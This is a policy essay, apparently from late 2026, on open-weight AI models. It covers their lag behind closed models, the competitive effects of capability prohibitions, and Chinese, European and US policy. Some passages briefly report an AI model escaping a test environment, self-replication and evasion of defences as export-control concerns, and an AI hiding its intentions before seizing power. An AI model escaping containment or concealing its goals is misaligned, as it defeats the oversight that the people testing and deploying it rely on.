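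The most recent figures come from a machine-learning researcher, Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures, for each major open-weight release, the time between the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the weights became public.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since 2023 | About 3 months |
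| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

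The lag does not seem to be steadily growing or shrinking. By Raschka's method it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set cannot fairly compare models from several years. Developers can also train their models on questions like those in public benchmarks, making the models look closer to the frontier than they are. Closed labs may also have had equally good models in private for months before releasing them.

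An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then reached 60. A customer choosing a model that month would have compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed model rather than the older one.

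### What the lag means for a fixed line

A prohibition that counts only safeguards that survive modification, as in the third draft of the pathogen clause, would turn the fairly stable lag between open-weight and closed models into one that grows every month. Suppose the best closed model reaches the forbidden capability on 1 January and open-weight developers reach it four months later, in May. They would then have to stop publishing stronger models, while closed labs could filter their services and continue. By the following January the best lawful open-weight model would be a year behind, and a year later two years behind.

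Prohibitions would concentrate frontier AI in fewer firms only if developers cannot separate the forbidden capability from the rest of the model. Hacking skills are harder to separate than virology knowledge, so a prohibition on hacking capabilities is much more likely to hold back open-weight models in general than one on virology capabilities.

If the line also forbids closed labs to build the capability, they would lose their lead in it instead of gaining a monopoly. Developer A would have to stop just below the line, and B would reach the same point a few months later. The objection about concentration therefore applies to the third draft but hardly at all to the first, which forbids every developer to build the capability.

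Even under the third draft, closed labs might offer the dangerous capability to only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But they would keep the right to sell the same model, with that capability filtered, for everything else, such as programming and legal research. That market is worth far more than any market for virology advice, and B could not enter it with published weights.

### Whether the lag gives society time to prepare

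Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI safety supporters should not use their political influence to restrict open weights now. He puts open-weight models about six months behind closed ones. If the closed labs had their own AI under control and open-weight AI turned out to be dangerous, the closed systems would have that time to warn people and help them prepare.

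He also expects human misuse to get worse gradually. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to small ones, and he thinks they would then ban open weights. He would rather save the effort for preventing AI from seizing power, because a clever AI would hide its intentions, so there might be no small disaster first.

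Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the mild and catastrophic stages. Effectiveness has to double about nine times to rise from 2 times to 1,000 times. If there is one attempt a year on average, the chance of at least one attempt in that interval is about 95% when effectiveness doubles every four months, and about 53% when it doubles every month. These rates are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the speed of progress. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

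More seriously, a ban after the first attack would not recall the model used in it, so the risk would depend on how dangerous the best published model already was by then. Six months is also much shorter than the years Amodei expected biological defence to take.

The argument works best for hacking, where attacks are frequent and a bad one would quickly attract attention. But it reassures open-weight developers only temporarily, because Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term. He would still let their defenders try, since trying has little downside.

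### Where a line would fall

A small change in wording could decide whether a hacking prohibition reaches open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and that four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten. A rule against any model that can complete the attack would have covered K3, but a rule against models that succeed at least half the time would have covered only closed ones.

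Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so an open-weight developer could break the first rule by chance.

By autumn, the best open-weight models had moved closer to any capability limit that states were likely to set. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the exploit benchmark that the two institutes had used for K3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and a model can do well on one benchmark while being further behind on others. But if states had set the limit at what Mythos Preview could do in April, an open-weight model would have been close to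 it by August.

There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks. Such a result does not show that a model gives an untrained person substantial help with a pathogen. A prohibition on models that give that much help might not yet cover any open-weight model.

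### How many developers a line would reach

The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in spring 2026 allow a rough count, although they measure general ability and not danger.

A threshold of 145 points would have covered at least nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The last four had each published the weights of a model above it. A threshold of 150 points would have covered at least six of the nine, and the data list only Moonshot's model as open-weight. A threshold of 155 points would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models at that level were all closed.

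The scores are uncertain enough to change the count. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its plausible range runs from about 148 to 159. A cautious regulator who used the top of the range would have stopped Moonshot at each of these lines.

A compute threshold would have divided models differently. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6×10^24 operations to train, below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. GPT-5 took well over 10^25, as did GPT-4 in 2023, which scores far lower than any of the four. Open-weight developers that train efficiently can stay below a compute threshold for years, but they lose that advantage under a capability threshold.

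Other counts of open developers are higher. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* found that six major labs, in three countries, have open-weight models competitive with the frontier. But the six include Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed and which would stay in the market under any of these lines.

A strict capability prohibition would directly stop perhaps one to four companies from publishing their best models, and in spring 2026 all four were Chinese. It would indirectly affect many more companies, because they host those models, adapt them or use the threat of switching to them to bargain with closed labs.

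### What customers could use instead

If publishing model weights were prohibited, Moonshot could stay in business by keeping its next model's weights private and selling access, as OpenAI does, so the number of frontier developers might not change. Customers, however, could no longer run their own copies of the model or choose who hosts it.

Hosting is already a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. The comparison needs some caution, because the Fireworks figure comes from a funding announcement and the OpenAI figure was months older.

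Private copies of the strongest models matter to fewer customers because those models are so large. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for serving it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the models an ordinary company could run on its own equipment are much weaker. The best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. If a prohibition covered K3, a company that can run only the smaller models would lose little, but a bank with its own data centre could lose a great deal.

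Many developers already have a closed supplier to fall back on. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The 29% would be most exposed to a prohibition, though most of them presumably don't need the strongest model. Large enterprises, unlike the surveyed developers, used closed models more than open ones (73% against 57%), according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

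Usage and revenue figures give different impressions of market share. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models by volume of text had open weights. But Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The closed providers' share may have changed by August 2026.

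OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that Chinese labs had 73% of OpenRouter's traffic in early December and American labs 19%. But American models had 81% of downloads in the app market in the third quarter, according to the Lowy Institute. By revenue or consumer use, AI was already concentrated in closed American firms without any prohibition.

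Counts of derivative models are a weaker guide to dependence. Xataka reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models have. A year earlier, Brooks had counted about 160,000 for Qwen and only slightly fewer for Llama. The two sets of figures evidently come from different counting methods, and many of the derivatives may have no users.

### What has happened to prices

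Mozilla calculates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 60-fold in 45 months, while open-weight models were available. Some of its price data came from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and signed the July letter on open weights. Business Standard reports that an earlier edition attributed much of the fall to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices sharply in 2024 and competitors had to respond. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered prices anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects.

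AISI's comparison is more independent because AISI does not sell models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks shared by Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are savings on tasks an open-weight model can already do reliably, so they are weak evidence about savings on harder work.

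Some companies have switched to open-weight models for such savings. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. The same article cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models. Plans are weaker evidence than Revolut's reported saving, but Revolut has not shown how much of that saving came from using open weights rather than from accepting a somewhat weaker model.

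UA.News reports that the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between January and November 2026. This average can fall without any price cuts if customers move to cheaper models. Customers would still benefit from having cheaper models available, but the figure does not separate open models from closed ones.

The closed labs appear to be under competitive pressure. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, and notes that both face competition from cheaper Chinese models. Xataka, citing The Information, says OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. Open-weight rivals may have contributed, but so could many other factors, such as the cost of serving free users.

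Published weights do not guarantee low prices. DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, according to Mozilla, then cut prices in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. But when a developer raises its price, customers can take its published model to another host, which they could not do with a closed model.

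A prohibition would leave existing copies of open-weight models in use, so work that those models can do should stay cheap. It is less certain that newer abilities would be cheap. In September, the best open model was two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on one index, at 30% of the list price. A company spending $1 million a year on Fable could have done the same work for about $300,000, if the two-point gap did not matter and both models used the same amount of text. If a hacking prohibition had kept that open model off the market, the company would have had to choose between an older open model and a closed one, at whatever discount closed labs offered to attract one another's customers. The pathogen clause would probably not have raised the company's costs.

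No competition authority appears to have estimated how a capability prohibition would affect this market. An authority would first have to decide whether open and closed models compete for the same customers. Revolut's switch suggests that they do in programming. The case is weaker in professional knowledge work. Mozilla concedes that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a rating of such work, so graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. The extent to which the models compete, and therefore the harm from a prohibition, may differ between kinds of work.

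### Sponsors who can leave

The open-weight competitors are few and well funded. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to the Blaze Media opinion piece *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Any of them could stop publishing model weights, as Meta temporarily did with its best model. An analyst quoted by UA.News thinks open models can bring customers to a company's cloud service or chips, but is unsure whether they will earn lasting revenue. If these companies were going to stop publishing anyway, a prohibition would reduce competition much less than its critics fear.

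In late 2026, however, new companies began to back open models. Nvidia and the AI company Reflection released open models for businesses in October, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was about three months behind the leading Chinese model, so it gave customers an alternative, though a weaker one.

If one developer stops releasing open-weight models, customers can switch to another that still does. After Meta withdrew in April, companies that wanted a strong open-weight model could turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. A prohibition would stop every developer at the same capability level, including any that had not yet entered the market, so no rival could lawfully publish a more capable model.

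## State-backed open-weight strategies in China and Europe

A prohibition can stop every developer only if every government with a capable developer enforces it. If the United States, Britain and the EU adopted the hypothetical clause on pandemic pathogens and China did not, a Chinese company could publish a model that broke the clause, and people in the countries that had adopted it could download the model. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and their government encourages them. European governments also pay for open models, though these have been weaker so far. But a government that pays for open models does not have to defend the release of a dangerous one, and in October 2026 China proposed export controls that could stop such a release.

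### One capable country outside the agreement

Suppose the leading labs are all in countries that have signed an agreement forbidding a capability they would otherwise reach on 1 January. They stop just short of it. The best developer in a country that has not signed is four months behind. It carries on, reaches the capability on 1 May and publishes the weights the same day, so the agreement has delayed the capability by four months.

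The agreement may not have delayed misuse at all. Without it, the leading labs would have kept their January models behind filters and account checks, and the outsider's May release would still have been the first such model that anyone could run without those safeguards. The agreement delays misuse only if a developer inside it would otherwise have published its model before May, or if thieves or jailbreakers would have defeated the closed labs' safeguards by then. Meanwhile, vaccine researchers in the signatory countries would have lost four months of use.

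The example depends on several assumptions:

- The outsider has enough chips and skill to reach the capability.
- Its progress does not depend on the leaders' models.
- It publishes the weights as soon as it can, instead of selling access.
- Its government neither joins the agreement nor stops the release for reasons of its own.

Open weights make the problem much worse. If the outsider only sold access, the signatories could block its website and payments, and the outsider could ban customers who asked about pathogens. Neither measure stops people from using weights they have already downloaded.

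Something close to the example happened in 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark, but a single benchmark does not show that the two models were equally dangerous.

Defenders of open weights argue that bad people will get the models anyway, so good people need them for defence. Scott Alexander quotes their slogan in Astral Codex Ten: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This argument holds only while some capable developer is free to publish, and AI Central found competitive open-weight labs in just three countries. An international agreement therefore depends much more on those countries signing than on having many signatories.

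### Whether the outsider could carry on alone

The assumption that the outsider makes its own progress matters most if the limit lasts. Suppose the signatories stay at the limit for two years. An outsider that doesn't need anyone else's models passes the limit after four months and ends up 20 months beyond it. If it moves at half speed once it has no stronger model to learn from, it ends up only 10 months beyond. If it cannot advance without a stronger model, it stops at the limit too.

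Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 started an argument about which of these describes China. Moonshot presented the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026. It soon ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, according to LeMagIT. The best American open-weight model, from Nvidia, ranked 19th.

Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips, which would have evaded American export controls.

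LeMagIT reports that experts TechCrunch consulted found the part about Fable implausible. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, but because of the suspension that month, Moonshot had only about 18 days of access before it presented K3. Refining a model of that size takes months. To learn from Fable in time, Moonshot would have needed an earlier, experimental version. It could still have learned from older American models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

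If this accusation is right and K3 depended on American models and chips, then stopping the American labs would slow Moonshot too, and a limit that China had not signed would achieve more than the four-month example suggests. Such a limit would achieve little if Moonshot could have built K3 unaided. American opponents of an international limit therefore can't easily argue at full strength both that Chinese labs depend on American work and that they would race ahead if the Americans stopped. The truth may lie between the two, since the head of DeepSeek blamed his company's difficulties on a shortage of chips, not of ideas.

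### The American response to Chinese models

American officials mostly treated K3 as a matter of theft and competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government would consider sanctioning Chinese companies whose covert distillation amounted to stealing, or adding them to its export blacklist. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, called Chinese distillation intellectual property theft. Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out that the US did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

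According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. There is no public sign that it had imposed a ban by early December, when Chinese labs' models still accounted for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Officials who wanted lighter regulation had already blocked the draft order on hosting. American startups also had reason to resist a ban. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a 22 July letter from Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies, in which nearly half of the founders surveyed said their products used open-weight models.

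Even a determined government might struggle to enforce a ban on open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council gives some difficult cases: an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a startup that improves one, and a derivative that somebody later hosts in Europe. The government could easily find a large cloud company that rented out K3, but it might never learn about a company using its own servers. It would also need a rule for how much a startup must change a model before it no longer counts as Chinese.

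The Atlantic Council concludes that governments should regulate conduct rather than code. That works for theft, where governments can sanction a company, but it works less well for a pathogen because of the general objections to use prohibitions.

These difficulties arise when a government tries to stop people using a model that is already public. If the Chinese government blocked Moonshot's release, there would be no copies to find. Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers on every continent adapt open-weight models. For an international red line, the Chinese government's rules on what its companies may publish therefore matter far more than US bans on downloading models.

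### What Chinese policy says about openness

The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI for years while also warning about it. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports cross-border open-source communities but also calls for them to follow safety rules. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through the economy. The policy backs open-source projects and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. In September 2025 the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that faults in an open model spread to whatever people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions.

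The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) traces much of Beijing's enthusiasm for open weights to DeepSeek's success in early 2025, which suggested that Chinese labs could keep up despite their shortage of computing power and get AI into use faster. These are reasons to support open weights in general, but they give China little reason to defend a model that helps an amateur make a virus.

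Xi Jinping gave a four-point speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot presented K3. His first point included a call to "encourage open source and openness", which persuaded some observers that China would keep releasing open-weight models whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the second point asked for AI to be secure and controllable. A key Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise requires equal emphasis on development and security. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

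There were already signs that China might restrict some releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. American models such as Mythos had heightened the officials' concern. The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saying that China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

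The report relied on three unnamed people, and two of the three companies already kept their best models closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* called the report suggestive but inconclusive. It said the evidence would be stronger if a lab that had published its best model started keeping it closed, or if an open-weight model appeared with limits that the government had required.

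### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so the proposal applies to open releases.

| Proposed treatment | What it covers | What it would mean for an open release |
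|---|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself | No licence available |
| Export licence | Weights and core technology of the most advanced models | Automatic licence |
| No control | Technology already public through open release or academic papers | None |

Self-replication and autonomous cyberattacks are also among the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. The draft is narrower than the scientists' statement because it would forbid exporting these abilities but not having them. A Chinese company could still build such a system for the government. But an export ban would be enough to address the four-month example, in which the harm comes from a file that anyone can download.

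Under the draft rules, a model counts as advanced if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the global top ten on some recognised measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including K3, and none above the computing threshold. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. The top-ten test is the vaguest, because the rankings could measure performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body.

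The controls would also cover more models over time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

China's export rules are easier on hosted services than on published weights, a disparity like the one open-weight advocates complain about elsewhere. According to the Commerce Ministry's answers in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app or its own online service is not exporting the technology. A developer could therefore sell access to the model abroad without a licence but would need one to publish its weights. The ministry promises to grant that licence almost immediately, so the difference may be small in practice.

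Colville examines that promise in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. China has issued automatic licences for goods since 2004, usually within ten working days, but has no established procedure for technology. A two-week wait would add little to the lag behind closed models, which most estimates put at several months. Colville thinks the government mainly wants to monitor releases, but adds that the system would let it delay or block them later. Thorbecke similarly writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

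For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed an open release and licensing abroad. The broadcaster had a reason to reassure foreign customers, but DeepSeek did publish DeepInfer, software that makes models run faster, four days after the announcement. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final.

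The hardest case is a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Automatic licences apply to restricted technologies, not banned ones. If officials apply the ban to any model that meets its thresholds for malicious code, Moonshot could not publish a sufficiently capable successor to K3. If they apply it only to purpose-built hacking tools, Moonshot could probably release the same model under an automatic licence. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said on 20 November, five days after the consultation closed, that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal on 3 December.

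Chinese officials defend the draft export controls with arguments similar to those for red lines. The Commerce Ministry warned that AI for malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. After the consultation, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) argued that security controls are compatible with open cooperation and that the danger comes from uncontrolled proliferation. China has other motives too. The draft also covers chip designs and solar panels, and ChinaTalk thinks several of the AI controls are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

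### Chinese releases after the announcement

Chinese companies began to change their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot similarly reduced those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August.

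These changes resemble the two developments Transpacifica had said to look for, but they do not prove that the government ordered them. Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Companies may also have worried about their reputations. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

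It is also unclear how long the reductions will last. If Moonshot only trained K3.1 Pro to refuse, someone like developer C could cheaply undo them.

Even so, Chinese developers no longer publish every model as soon as they can. Some of the leading ones have held back weights or weakened models, and the government has proposed a ban on exporting some dangerous AI capabilities. China took these steps without a treaty, and Beijing could reverse them just as easily. If American labs stopped at a capability limit while China was free to continue, Chinese officials might decide that the benefits of publishing had become too great to give up.

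### European money for open models

European governments support open models mainly to depend less on foreign suppliers. The EU helps to fund OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025 on open models for European languages, with a budget of about €37 million. The EU also gives researchers and startups time on public supercomputers and plans much larger "gigafactories" for training AI. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They published its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can study it far more thoroughly than they can study K3.

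These projects are far below any capability limit that states are likely to set. OpenEuroLLM's budget is less than 1% of what DeepSeek reportedly raised. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3×10^24 operations, below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Mistral is Europe's strongest contender, but its Medium 3.5 model ranked 21st on the index where K3 ranked fourth.

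In 2026, Europe therefore could not have broken a capability limit set near the frontier. If Macron's plan to make Mistral a frontier developer succeeds, an agreement between the United States and China alone will no longer be enough to maintain such a limit.

European governments have supported openness while accepting limits. The AI Act does not exempt the most capable open-weight models from its duties. Germany joined France and Italy in asking for self-regulation in 2023, then accepted the Act's binding duties a few months later. It was not among the nine governments that had signed the Paris Call by 10 November 2026, but that is weak evidence of how it would vote on a ban limited to pathogens.

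| Government | How it supports open models | Limits it has adopted or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| China | Policies for open-source projects, automatic licences | Draft export ban on AI for malicious code, licences for advanced weights |
| EU | Less paperwork, public computing | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| France | Public backing for Mistral | The Paris Call's commitments on testing and safety standards |
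| United States | Endorsement in its AI Action Plan | Voluntary review before release, threatened sanctions over distillation |

None of the four appears to have argued that developers should be free to publish a model that helps people start a pandemic. The four differ mainly over who should test models and which dangers justify a restriction. The Centre for Future Generations compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain in early 2026 and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

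### A shared interest in preventing biological weapons

An agreement on pathogens would be the easiest for an outsider to join, because a country that publishes a dangerous model would be exposed to any resulting pandemic. Suppose a release would earn a country $5 billion but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that would cost it $10 trillion. The expected cost to the country is $10 billion, twice the gain, even if its government ignores harm to foreigners. The country would do better to publish the model without the virology capabilities.

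Governments have less reason to agree on hacking. A state can hope that most victims will be abroad, and its own spies may want the tools. China's draft controls would forbid the export of hacking abilities but let China keep them.

Analysts told AFP before the Beijing summit in May that Xi and Trump were both worried about AI-designed biological weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The October draft would ban exports of some technologies involving disease-causing microbes to protect human health, the Commerce Ministry said in answers published in full by IT之家. The ban would cover laboratory technology, not language models, but a government that will not export such technology has little reason to allow chatbots to provide instructions for it. Amodei also thought biological weapons were the issue on which China was most likely to cooperate.

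### Common tests

The two governments would need to agree on what counts as substantial help with a pathogen. Open weights make part of this easier. The Wire China argues that researchers anywhere can inspect a published model, so neither country has to trust the other's report. Foreign researchers can't inspect a closed model unless its developer gives them access.

But inspection after publication can only show that a country has broken the agreement, so preventing a dangerous release requires somebody to test the model beforehand. The British and American institutes could test K3 before its weights were published because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service first. A developer that published the weights straight away would give foreign testers no chance to do this, so an agreement might require a short period of hosted access before every release above a certain level.

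Secrecy is another obstacle. Chinese testers cannot use the classified cyber benchmark from the American government's voluntary review, and a detailed test of how much a model helps with pathogens could itself reveal dangerous information. The two countries could begin by comparing methods on harmless substitutes, such as the laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial with beginners.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

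In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24. This was the first aim he announced for talks with China, and it was close to the purpose of the pathogen clause. A government can pursue that aim with a closed model by checking the developer's customers and protecting the weights, but with an open-weight model it has to prevent publication or ensure that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

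Progress since then has been mostly procedural. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit later that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and a further round of talks in November.

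On the eve of those talks, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* confirms the plan and adds his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Exchanging practices would not oblige either government to stop a model that failed its tests. The firmest result Bessent reported from the November summit was the unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions. That understanding concerns how AI is used and would not affect what Moonshot or Meta publishes.

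The two presidents also want different things from the talks. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that Xi asked for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump made clear beforehand that he did not want to slow its development. That disagreement would probably prevent a general limit on frontier AI. It matters less for the pathogen clause, which would let both countries keep building stronger models as long as those models did not give untrained people this kind of help.

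The United States may find that clause harder to enforce against open-weight developers than China would. If China adopts its draft, it will be able to refuse a company a licence before the company publishes its weights, whereas American developers can decline their government's review. The Commerce Department used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's closed models in June, but nobody has tested whether those controls could stop an American company from publishing weights online.
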